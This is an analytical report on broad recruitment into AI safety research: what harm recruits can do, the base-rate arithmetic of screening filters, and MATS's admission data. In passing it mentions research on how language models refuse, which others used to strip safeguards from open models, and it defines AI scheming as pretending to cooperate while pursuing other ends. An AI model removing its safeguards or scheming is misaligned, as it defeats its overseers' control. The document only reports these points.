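# Screening and norms to limit harm from broad recruitment into AI safety research

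## How AI safety recruits widely and what harm a recruit can do

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that would affect all of humanity. Much of the work is technical: researchers test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, examine the internal workings of neural networks, and develop training methods that make systems behave more as people intend. Other work deals with the laws, standards and company policies that govern how developers build and release AI systems. The field is small and recent. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

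Much of that growth came from deliberate recruitment. Funders, training programmes and AI companies practise broad recruitment, bringing in people from many backgrounds in the hope of finding the few who will contribute most. Some newcomers may do harm, for instance by helping to build more dangerous systems or by vouching for an unsafe one. Admission tests, mentorship, funders' checks and review before publication can act as filters against that risk by stopping or changing a person's entry, project or publication.

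### Routes into the field

Newcomers often start with a course or a student group. BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people with its introductory courses on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time jobs in AI safety. That is close to the count for the whole field, little more than a thousand, so probably either the definition of such a job is loose or the field has grown very fast since 2025.

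A would-be researcher's usual next step is a fellowship, which involves working on a research project under a mentor for some months. One of the largest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), whose main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. MATS welcomes applicants with any level of experience and does not require earlier work on AI safety. AI companies also run fellowships. OpenAI invites applicants from social science and cybersecurity as well as computer science. Fellows do real research. In one project, fellows at Anthropic found that a model that prefers owls can pass on that preference to a second model through number sequences unrelated to owls.

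Other people enter on a personal grant for independent work, or go straight into a job. Many combine the routes. Marius Hobbhahn did safety research on a grant during a PhD, joined MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Bergal (2026), who describes his path and several others in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, works at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Bergal's team there gave away over $150 million in 2025 to increase the supply of people working on catastrophic risks. The team surveyed 329 people in 2023, and 60% named a programme it funded among the four main influences on their careers. That share is probably too high, because the funder ran the survey itself and found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting.

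For the summer 2026 round of MATS, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*). The programme had planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Four rounds earlier, it had received 1,184 completed applications (MATS, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek 2026), a review of published material on hiring, gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows graduating from all programmes in 2026, but does not explain how it was calculated. 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure of around 2,000, which it credits to Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes. The two estimates may well have the same source. If either is roughly right, one year's fellows could outnumber everyone who worked full time in the field in 2025.

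Recruitment is broad in that almost anyone may apply and many programmes run at once, but entry is hard. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by Żurek's count. They select mostly for research skill, which does not guarantee that a person will notice when a project could do damage.

### The argument for trying many people

The case for broad recruitment starts from the fact that research impact is very uneven and hard to predict. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, with top performers considerably more productive than their peers and often a wide gap between the best candidate for a post and the next. MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round. (Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so these figures probably understate how well applications separate strong from weak candidates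 across the whole pool.) *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior colleagues. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If a few people produce most of the value and nobody can pick them out beforehand, the way to find them is to try many people and accept that most will achieve little.

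The conclusion also assumes that the most a programme can lose on a recruit who does not excel is a stipend and some supervision time. If a few recruits can do harm on the scale at which the best do good, the possible loss is much larger, and the worst recruits matter as well as the best. The size of the gain from adding people is also uncertain. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part.

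### Kinds of harmful contribution

A harmful contribution is work or conduct by a member of the field that leaves the world less safe than it would otherwise have been. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, June 2026) catalogues ways this might happen. It opens by quoting Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder that became Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky puts the balance between good and harm in such work at "worse than 51/49", because people tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. Schmied is a little more hopeful, tentatively putting the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60%.

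Half of Schmied's eight entries concern the direction of the field. For example, preventing an AI takeover might make a takeover by some group of humans more likely, and future AI systems might have interests that safety measures would violate. These may be serious worries, but screening newcomers could not settle them. A fifth entry concerns broad recruitment itself: growth and professionalisation may erode the field's integrity, even if no single recruit is to blame. The remaining three are harms an individual can do: advancing AI capabilities, misleading people about safety, and turning people against the cause. Two harms not on Schmied's list belong with these three, releasing hazardous findings and wasting scarce mentoring.

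**Advancing capabilities.** Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer, and safety research can have the same effect. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped to develop this method, which also made language models far more useful as products. Schmied notes that people now worry that research on the internals of models and tests of what models can do will also advance capabilities. Schmied adds that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people who train in safety research also go on to work on capabilities. In an August 2025 comment on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Michael Dickens cited data on MATS alumni in which 80% were working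 on AI safety and 10% on capabilities.

The movement of people and methods is therefore documented, but the claim that it brought dangerous systems significantly closer is conjecture. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky predicted that if everyone who regards AI as very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would on balance be worse off. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through marriage to one of its founders, so this estimate is not disinterested. Even if it is correct, it describes an average, and one widely adopted method could have a much larger effect than one typical employee.

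**Releasing hazardous findings.** *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which came out of a MATS project from the winter of 2023–24, explained how language models refuse harmful requests. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) reports that this line of work now underlies popular open models with their safeguards removed. We can only guess how much damage people have done with those models, and how soon someone else would have found the same thing.

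**Misleading reassurance.** A safety method that only partly works can lead people to think a problem is solved and move on. Karnofsky gives roughly this example about a method for detecting whether an AI system is scheming, that is, pretending to cooperate while it pursues other ends. DiGiovanni's compilation *Quotes* reproduces the passage at length. It also includes a subtler argument from the writer Wei Dai, that even research without mistakes can do harm. Wei Dai argues that company leaders will hold back a system while a danger they understand remains unsolved, so solving it can lead them to release the system while dangers they don't understand remain. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on Schmied's list, suspects companies of recruiting idealistic young people for safety work that is little more than public relations. All of this is conjecture so far, and none of these writers points to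 a particular system that a company released because of a faulty safety result.

**Using up mentors' time.** A MATS fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, so even a fellow who gets nothing out of the programme takes up 10 hours or more of an established researcher's time. The shortage of mentors' time is well attested. In 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025, a recurring theme was that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops. The loss from any one poor choice of fellow can't be observed, because nobody knows what a rejected applicant would have done with the place. This is the mildest of the five harms, and it arises mainly because the same hours could have been put to better use.

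**Damaging the field's standing.** Karnofsky describes a person who does excellent safety work but irritates one important individual at the wrong moment, and reports hearing many such stories. Karnofsky thinks AI policy is especially exposed to this because, for almost any goal, some coalition wants the exact opposite. 80,000 Hours mentions a broader complaint, that the field has slowed political coordination by linking AI safety with liberal politics. The evidence for both is anecdotal, and this harm is difficult to confirm because a policymaker who stops returning calls rarely explains why.

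80,000 Hours has seen recruitment backfire but considers this significantly rarer than success, and Bergal likewise judges that the good has substantially outweighed the bad. Neither gives a count. Both know the field well, but they also have a stake in the matter, since 80,000 Hours encourages people to take up AI safety careers and Bergal's team funds programmes that recruit and train them.

### Ill will, error and bad luck

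The same damage can have different causes, and what a filter can do about it depends on the cause. Some harm comes from ill will or dishonesty. The clearest case near the field is Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose foundation funded AI safety work and whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. Bergal cites his actions as an example of the substantial negatives to weigh against the field's achievements.

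Recruits can also cause harm by mistake, when they mean well but misjudge the situation and take a step that a better-informed colleague would have advised against. A fellow might post a finding online without asking who could misuse it, or describe a narrow test as proof that a model is safe. A sincere person can also make a grave error. One reader of Schmied's list added the possibility that people who accept the arguments about AI doom will conclude that violence is necessary.

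Sound choices can also turn out badly. Karnofsky imagines a promising line of research that draws people away from another approach and then fails, when the neglected approach would have worked. A careful reviewer with the information available at the time would have approved the project. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be an example, but people in the field still disagree about whether it was good or bad for safety.

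Most filters in use or under discussion address error, where they can help most because a mentor or reviewer can supply the knowledge or caution that a newcomer lacks. Ill will is harder to catch with an application form, since a dishonest applicant can give the same answers as an honest one. Past conduct is likely to be better evidence. Screening can do almost nothing about sound choices that turn out badly, except perhaps favour steps that people can later reverse. A count of everything that went wrong would therefore overstate what better screening could have prevented.

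### The order in which filters act

A fellow's path through MATS follows the usual sequence of admission, supervision, funding, sharing and publication. MATS selects fellows through an application in several stages. Mentors then see the work every week, and fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through the programme. At the end, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent rounds MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. By then, fellows have usually shared their results with colleagues and presented them at a symposium. The last decision is whether to publish, and in what form.

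People who screen at later stages have more evidence to judge. An admissions reader must guess what a stranger will do, while a reviewer before publication can examine the finding itself. But by then the mentor has already spent hours on the researcher, and dozens of people may already have heard about a hazardous result in conversation. The order of the filters also varies. A researcher on a personal grant meets the funder first and may never have a mentor, and someone who works alone on savings can post a paper online without passing any filter.

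## When a filter for rare harms is worth its errors

Any filter will let through some harmful people or papers (misses) and stop some good ones (false alarms). Probably few newcomers to AI safety would do serious harm, so even a fairly accurate filter is likely to stop more good people than harmful ones. The filter can still be worthwhile if each harmful person would do enough damage, and a short calculation shows how much damage is enough.

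### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply to a fellowship and 20 of them would do serious harm if admitted. The base rate, or the share of harmful applicants before any filtering, is 2%. The admissions team rejects everyone flagged by a filter that catches 60% of the harmful applicants and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It turns away 12 harmful people and 98 good ones, so only 11% of those rejected would have done harm. Among the 890 who pass, 8 are harmful, which lowers the rate from 2% to 0.9%.

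How likely a flagged person is to be harmful depends partly on the base rate, the share of harmful people among those screened. It is easy to ignore this and conclude that if a filter catches 60% of harmful people, someone it flags is 60% likely to be harmful. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, noticed fellow psychologists making this mistake with diagnostic tests.

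Security agencies face a similar problem when they screen staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie-detector tests, gives an example of 10,000 employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators. A test set to catch 16 of the 20 would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. That calculation assumes an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Real polygraph screening is very unlikely to be that accurate, according to the review.

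### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of harmful people the filter catches, and *f* the share of good people it wrongly stops. Let *H* be the average harm that a harmful person would do and *V* the average value that a good person would add, measured in the same units. With no filter, each applicant is worth on average

(1 − *p*)·*V* − *p*·*H*.

With the filter, only a share 1 − *f* of the good people and 1 − *s* of the harmful people get in, so the average becomes

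(1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*)·*V* − *p*·(1 − *s*)·*H*.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *p*·*s*·*H* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*V*. The filter pays if this is positive, that is, if

*p*·*s*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*V*.

In the example, 0.02 × 0.6 × *H* must exceed 0.98 × 0.1 × *V*, so *H* must be more than about 8.2 times *V*. The same figure comes from dividing the 98 good people stopped by the 12 harmful ones. (This leaves out the cost of running the filter, which would raise the bar a little.)

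The result depends heavily on the base rate. In the table, the filter stays the same and only the share of harmful applicants changes.

| Base rate | Harmful people stopped, per 10,000 applicants | Good people stopped, per 10,000 applicants | Harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 900 | 1.5 × *V* |
| 2% | 120 | 980 | 8.2 × *V* |
| 0.2% | 12 | 998 | 83 × *V* |

The National Research Council reached the same conclusion about polygraphs. When it varied the test's accuracy, the cutoff and the base rate, the base rate mattered by far the most. A stricter cutoff cannot solve the problem, because a test of given accuracy can catch more harmful people only by stopping more good ones.

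Few admissions teams could estimate *H* or *V*, but they may find it easier to say what level of risk they would accept. Doctors use this approach to judge medical tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because a 20% risk means odds of one to four. An admissions team that would turn down an otherwise good applicant over a 5% chance of serious harm treats *H* as 19 times *V*. The filter in the example is worth using for that team, but not for one that would accept a risk of up to 20%.

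Vickers and colleagues also compare each test with the two simplest policies, treating everyone and treating no one. The equivalents here are admitting everyone and closing the programme. Of the 890 people who pass the filter, 882 are good and 8 are harmful, so if *H* were more than about 110 times *V*, even the filtered intake would do more harm than good. The filter is therefore the best of the three policies when *H* is between about 8 and 110 times *V*. On these numbers, if a harmful recruit does thousands of times as much harm as a typical recruit does good, the programme shouldn't run without a much better filter.

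Nobody knows the values of *p*, *s*, *f*, *H* or *V* for AI safety. The National Research Council faced a similar lack of data and advised against basing polygraph policy on a numerical cost-benefit analysis. The rule is more useful for identifying which assumption a disagreement depends on. For example, two people may agree on the filter's accuracy and disagree about screening only because they assume different base rates.

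### Combining two filters

Suppose the admissions team adds a second filter with the same error rates as the first, and the two filters' errors are independent. The team could reject anyone flagged by either filter, or only people flagged by both.

| Rule | Harmful people stopped (of 20) | Good people stopped (of 980) | Harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 12 (60%) | 98 (10%) | 8.2 × *V* |
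| Reject on either flag | 16.8 (84%) | 186.2 (19%) | 11.1 × *V* |
| Reject only on both flags | 7.2 (36%) | 9.8 (1%) | 1.4 × *V* |

Requiring both flags nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets in almost two thirds of the harmful people. It has the lowest break-even figure, but that does not make it the best rule, because each figure only compares a rule with having no filter. The two-filter rules differ in how they treat people with exactly one flag. There are about 186 such people, of whom 9.6 on average are harmful, or one for every 18.4 good people. The team should therefore reject people with either flag if *H* is more than 18.4 times *V*, and only those with both flags if it is less.

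Requiring both flags also lets the team run a cheap filter on all 1,000 applicants and save the expensive check for the 110 it flags. Doctors often work this way, giving many women mammograms and doing biopsies only on those whose scans look suspicious. The filter raises the base rate of harmful people from 2% to 11% among those who get the second check, so that check produces few false alarms for each harmful person it catches.

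All of this depends on the two filters making errors independently. Two interviewers who read the same file may well both distrust odd career histories. If the second filter also flagged half of the good applicants flagged by the first, requiring both flags would stop 5% of good applicants instead of 1%, and the break-even figure would rise from 1.4 to 6.8. The National Research Council notes that when examiners see each other's verdicts before giving their own, they agree more often, which looks like reliability, but the final decision is likely to be less accurate.

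A researcher who passes through admission, mentorship, a funder's check and review before publication meets several filters in turn. If any one of them can reject the researcher, the sequence works like the rule of rejecting on either flag. Five independent vetoes with the error rates in the example would catch 99% of harmful people but also stop 41% of good ones. The fifth would stop about 64 good people who had passed the first four and, on average, 0.3 of a harmful person, so it would be worth adding only if *H* were more than about 209 times *V*. A field that keeps adding vetoes after each bad incident could easily pass the point where another one helps. Later checks are easier to justify if they can change a project instead of ending it, or if the people running them have evidence that earlier reviewers lacked.

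### What a false alarm costs

*V* is an average over the good people whom the filter rejects, and they may not be typical. The case for broad recruitment depends on a few contributors accounting for much of the value. Suppose that 10 of the 980 good applicants would each contribute 100 times as much as an ordinary one. If the filter's false alarms are random, about one of the 98 good people rejected will be among those 10, and each rejection will lose the work of about 2 ordinary contributors on average. If the filter tends to flag unusual people and rejects 5 of the 10, the average loss rises to about 6. For the filter to break even, a harmful person would then have to do enough damage to cancel out the work of 49 ordinary contributors, instead of 16. An interviewer who marks people down for eccentric views or an irregular education could plausibly cause this, but nobody has measured how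 often outstanding researchers are rejected this way.

A limit on places, however, reduces the loss from a wrong rejection. MATS has far more applicants than places, so when it wrongly rejects one person, another usually takes the place. The programme then loses only the difference between what the two would have contributed, which may be tiny for applicants near the cutoff and very large for someone exceptional. Rejected applicants may also get into other programmes. If good and harmful people do so equally often, the break-even ratio stays the same, but the filter achieves less because some of the harm moves elsewhere.

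Wrongly flagging a paper can lose much less value than wrongly rejecting a person, because the work can still be used. Researchers can take out a detail, wait a few months or share the paper privately with those who need it. A paper's smaller size doesn't reduce the total loss by itself. Suppose each of the 1,000 applicants would write ten papers of equal value, and each harmful person would do all their damage through one of them. A reviewer with the same error rates would catch 12 of the 20 harmful papers and wrongly flag 998 others, together worth about 100 careers. If those 998 papers were lost entirely, screening papers would be no better than screening people. If delay or cuts removed only a fifth of their value, the loss would fall to about 20 careers, and the break-even figure would fall from 8.3 times the value of a good career to about 1.7. A reviewer can also read the finding itself,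 which should mean fewer errors than an admissions team makes in predicting a stranger's behaviour.

For similar reasons, the National Research Council expected false alarms to do less harm when an agency screens job applicants than when it screens scientists it has already trained. It also expected misses to do more harm when the person screened has access to more sensitive information. Applied to AI safety, this reasoning would justify light screening for an introductory course and much stricter checks before someone gets access to dangerous findings or unreleased models.

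The formula leaves out deterrence and false reassurance, both of which the same review took seriously. A filter may deter harmful people who expect it to catch them, but it may also deter good people who fear a false alarm. The review found little scientific evidence about what makes deterrence work. A filter can also give false reassurance. Officials in several US agencies told its authors that someone who passed a polygraph was "cleared", although a pass revealed very little. In the invented example, passing the filter lowers an applicant's chance of being harmful from 2% to 0.9%. If mentors relaxed their supervision because admissions had already screened everyone, the 8 harmful people who got in could do more damage than they would have without a filter.

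### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out how well a filter works, a programme would need to know what the people it rejected would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court can see whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether one kept in jail would have. Similarly, a bank never finds out whether a person it refused would have repaid the loan.

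A decision-maker who learns only from accepted cases can become increasingly confident in a bad rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which the decision-maker accepts one type of applicant, sees only successes and refits the rule to them. Because every visible case supports the rule, refitting pushes the rule to its most extreme setting.

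The admissions team in the invented example would be in this position. At best, it would eventually see that 8 of the 890 people it admitted, or 0.9%, were harmful. It would never learn that it had rejected 12 harmful people and 98 good ones. It would see the same rate if the filter were useless and fewer of the applicants had been harmful.

MATS offers a rare, partial view of people whom a filter would normally have removed. In the summer 2026 round, it scored applicants for empirical research and sent the top scorers on to mentors, but it also advanced some others by special routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 14 people who advanced because of a high coding-test result. Mentors put 5 of them on their ranked lists of candidates, compared with none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. Another 14 had failed the scoring stage but had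 trained with Neel Nanda, a researcher who runs a separate selection process, and 8 of them made a list, possibly through that process. None of the other 892 people rejected at that stage made a list, but mentors do not normally see such applicants, so this is no evidence that they were weak.

These groups are very small, and a place on a mentor's list reflects only the mentor's prediction that someone will do good research. Still, the results suggest that some people below the line appealed to mentors as much as many above it did. The results don't show whether any of those people would do harm.

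### Too few people to count

Even among people whom programmes admit, serious harm may be too rare to measure. MATS reported 446 fellows over its first four years. Even if somebody had followed all of them and found no serious harm, that could be luck. (Nobody has published such a count, and some people might include the MATS project on how models refuse requests, which others used to strip safeguards from open models.) *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) describes the rule of three for such cases. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. For 446 fellows, that limit is about 0.7%.

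The rule comes from finding the highest true rate at which a clean record would not be surprising. If each fellow had a 0.7% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that all 446 would do none is about 5%. Even at that low rate, roughly 13 to 17 of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows whom Żurek expects to graduate in 2026 would do serious harm.

The 0.7% figure is a cautious upper limit, so it shouldn't be used as the best estimate in the break-even rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper limit chosen out of caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using everything known about the likely rate. At 0.7%, the filter in the example breaks even when *H* is about 25 times *V*. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely, and then saw 446 harmless fellows, would expect a rate of about 0.2%. The filter would then break even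 when *H* is about 75 times *V*, so using the upper limit makes it look three times as good.

Comparing two groups takes far more people. Suppose a new filter cuts the rate of serious harm among fellows from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group. At 126 offers a round, MATS would need about 18 rounds to fill one group. A programme could use a filter for years without anyone being able to tell whether it halved the rate of serious harm or had no effect.

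### The audit of 17 programmes

Programmes have done little to measure even their benefits, which are much more common than serious harms and so should be easier to measure. Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit of 17 talent programmes found no comparison groups, and only two programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Only one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

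Without a comparison group, a programme can easily take credit for outcomes that are due to whom it selected. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Survey results also depend on who responds. MATS describes its 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The survey covers publications, funding and jobs, and someone whose work had gone badly wrong would have little reason to fill it in.

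Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely made the admission cutoff with those who just missed it. In this method, called regression discontinuity, an analyst plots a later outcome against the application score, fits a trend on each side of the cutoff, and looks for a jump where admission begins. If applicants on either side are otherwise alike, the programme probably caused the jump. The main outcome would be full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which analysts could often check from public profiles. Most programmes already have the scores, but they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis to use them.

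*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study that used this approach on grants. Applicants just above a funding threshold later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it. The comparison is convincing only if scores do not sharply separate the two groups by ability. Thomas-Walters thinks they do not in AI safety, where assessors' early ratings of junior researchers have been poor guides to who later excelled.

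A lottery among similarly strong applicants is a cleaner method, because chance alone separates the winners from the losers. A study of New York City schools by the economist Atila Abdulkadiroglu and co-authors used both lotteries and admission cutoffs. Schools with the city's top grade raised achievement overall, but the gains appeared only at those that admitted by lottery. Top-graded schools that selected their pupils had no measurable effect. A fellowship with impressive alumni could likewise have no measurable effect on the people it selects.

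### Objections from MATS

In the discussion of the audit, a commenter suggested that MATS choose fellows by lottery for one round, and Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, objected. Kidd argued that there may be only a few years before AI matches human abilities, so a round with slightly weaker fellows could do lasting damage by wasting the best mentors' time. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept someone drawn at random. The most valuable results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

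These are substantial objections to a lottery, but they have little force against Thomas-Walters's proposal because, as Thomas-Walters replied, a study of past rounds requires no random admissions and no change to mentors' choices. A commenter who favoured a lottery said that drawing names need not be unfair if strong candidates' application scores differ mostly by chance and applicants know the rules beforehand.

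Kidd also said that MATS aims mainly to speed people into safety careers, whether or not they would have got there eventually. Thomas-Walters answered that this makes the comparison easier, since analysts can measure the time to a first job for both groups. Kidd's harder point is that jobs and papers may be poor measures of whether a programme reduces catastrophic risk, and he gave the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. Comparing careers cannot settle that question, though it could still show whether a programme changes careers.

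Kidd first said that an independent analysis would not necessarily be better than Coefficient Giving's detailed but unpublished reviews of MATS. Kidd later agreed that independent work by a capable team would be preferable, and said that only a conflict of interest prevented an offer to fund it. A programme that analyses its own records in private can choose to publish only flattering results. Thomas-Walters recommends that analysts publicly register their outcomes and methods before seeing the data.

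Other commenters questioned how much could be learned from a near-miss study when a few people produce most of the value. One, who has rated applicants for the training programme ML4Good, guessed that the top three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cutoff would miss them. Thomas-Walters conceded that the method estimates the effect only for borderline applicants, which helps a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but not whether it should exist. The strongest applicants might have succeeded without the programme. Most programmes would also have to pool their data because their cohorts are small.

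The audit and the debate over it are about benefits to careers. There is even less evidence about harm, and a near-miss study would not necessarily provide it. Programmes mostly set their cutoffs by research skill, and a person who would do harm could be anywhere in that ranking, including at the top. Before a study could measure harm, programmes would have to decide what counts as harm and record it for rejected applicants as well as fellows.

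One possible starting point is to count the people who go on to work on AI capabilities, since such work is visible from public profiles and much more common than disaster. In the data that Dickens cited, 10% of MATS alumni were doing it. A study comparing two randomly assigned groups would need about 430 people in each to detect a fall from 10% to 5%. Several programmes could reach that size together. But a job in capabilities research is only a rough sign of harm, and the study would miss a hazardous paper or a false assurance of safety from someone who stayed in safety research.

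## Admission tests in training programmes

Admission is the first filter for most newcomers, and the most detailed evidence on how well it works comes from MATS. A set of 31 analyses of MATS's selection process, dated 10 May 2026, covers the five rounds up to its tenth, in summer 2026. The website that hosts the analyses names no author, and MATS's public admissions pages do not mention them. But they are very probably an internal MATS document, because they use applicants' scores and mentors' ratings and include recommendations for the next round. References to a file called CLAUDE.md suggest that someone produced at least part of the document with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Several of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

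### One application in summer 2026

An applicant began with a general form, which took most people one to two hours by MATS's estimate. The applicant described their background and motivation and picked one or more research tracks, such as empirical work, theory or policy. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It passed 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants, or about 90%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

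In the second stage, a language model scored the remaining applications against a rubric. For the empirical track, which attracted 1,683 of the applicants, the formula was

score = 0.50·*R* + 0.35·*T* + 0.15·*S*,

where *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical execution and *S* for soft skills. Technical execution was itself a weighted average:

*T* = 0.50·(machine-learning engineering) + 0.30·(software engineering) + 0.20·(mathematics).

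The rubric also discounted research skills from other fields. It multiplied *R* by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the mentors' work directly, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it came from a distant one. This matters to a programme that hopes to recruit widely, because the discount can place a strong researcher from a distant field below a weaker one from a relevant field. Suppose each part is marked from 0 to 4, like the total, and two applicants differ only in research. A perfect 4 from a distant field adds 0.50 × 0.60 × 4 = 1.2 points, while a 2.5 from a directly relevant field adds 0.50 × 1 × 2.5 = 1.25 points. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* acknowledges that the programme chose its weights by judgment and did not fit them to data.

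About 600 of the top scorers in the empirical track went on to be considered by mentors. Including applicants from the other tracks and some special routes, 804 people reached this stage. Each applied to particular streams (a mentor, or a group of mentors, with a shared research agenda). Mentors read the applications and invited some people to interviews or work tests. Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran a stream together, set a five-hour engineering task. Mentors put 189 people on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 and waitlisted the other 63.

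It is unclear how much people supervised the language model. MATS's call for applications mentions reference checks, coding tests and interviews but no automated screening. Its *Program Talent Manager* job advert describes staff and contractors reviewing applications.

The model also advised mentors on who would suit each stream. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares that advice with 257 places on mentors' lists and finds that the model had recommended the person for that stream in 251 cases. But the model recommended 91% of all the pairings it considered, so recommending the same number at random would have matched about 91% of the mentors' choices. The strength of a recommendation was more informative. Mentors listed 6% of the people whom the model recommended strongly, 2% of those it recommended weakly, and less than 1% of those it advised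 against. However, mentors could see the advice and may have followed it. The comparison also leaves out the 212 people whom the model stopped at the first stage, so it can't show how many good researchers were among them.

### Changes for autumn 2026

In the 2025 process, MATS had each mentor review their own applicants independently. It centralised part of the review in the next round and all of it in summer 2026. It kept the central stages for autumn 2026, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* announced new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. Applicants to the empirical track took a coding test and a test of research taste, which is the ability to choose promising questions and experiments. Policy applicants did an analytical writing exercise instead, according to Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026).

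One person who got in that autumn describes the process in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026). The new coding test was mostly about writing good evaluations of a language model's output. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently among the lowest scores reported online, and had no machine-learning experience on their CV. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, as did two other programmes, the Astra fellowship and OpenAI's own safety fellowship. The ninth stream, run by OpenAI's safety team, invited them to a 25-minute interview, which they attribute mainly to an essay, and then accepted them. The application took 35 to 40 hours. This is one successful applicant's account, but it shows how far assessors can disagree about the same person within a few months, even at the same company.

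For winter 2027, MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test to the first application form and, for some empirical applicants, a coding assessment of three to five hours. Final offers depend on mentors' rankings of applicants and applicants' rankings of streams.

Written answers have become harder to interpret. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that in summer 2026 a detection tool flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of the applicants it checked. Such tools make mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to correct their English. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now warns that applicants who use a language model without permission may be disqualified.

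### The coding test

In earlier rounds, MATS gave applicants a standard commercial coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines whether high scorers were more likely to get in, and whether they then did better in the programme. It measures the link between scores and admission with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who got in has a higher test score than a randomly chosen applicant who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

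It answers the second question with a correlation, which can range from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that fellows with higher test scores tended to get higher mentor ratings, and 0 means no tendency either way.

| Round | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

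The test predicted admission fairly well, but it didn't predict how mentors would rate the fellows. The admission result is partly circular, since reviewers in these rounds could see the scores and probably used them. The mentor result is more informative. Across the three rounds combined, the correlation between test scores and mentor ratings was about −0.09 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.23 to 0.05), so even a modest positive relationship among fellows is unlikely.

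Coding skill may still be useful in research. Mentors rate only the people who get in, which can hide a real relationship between test scores and performance. Suppose a test correlated 0.5 with later performance across all applicants, and a programme admitted only the top 6% of scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among the people admitted would be only about 0.2. Their scores would all be similar, so differences in their performance would come mostly from other things.

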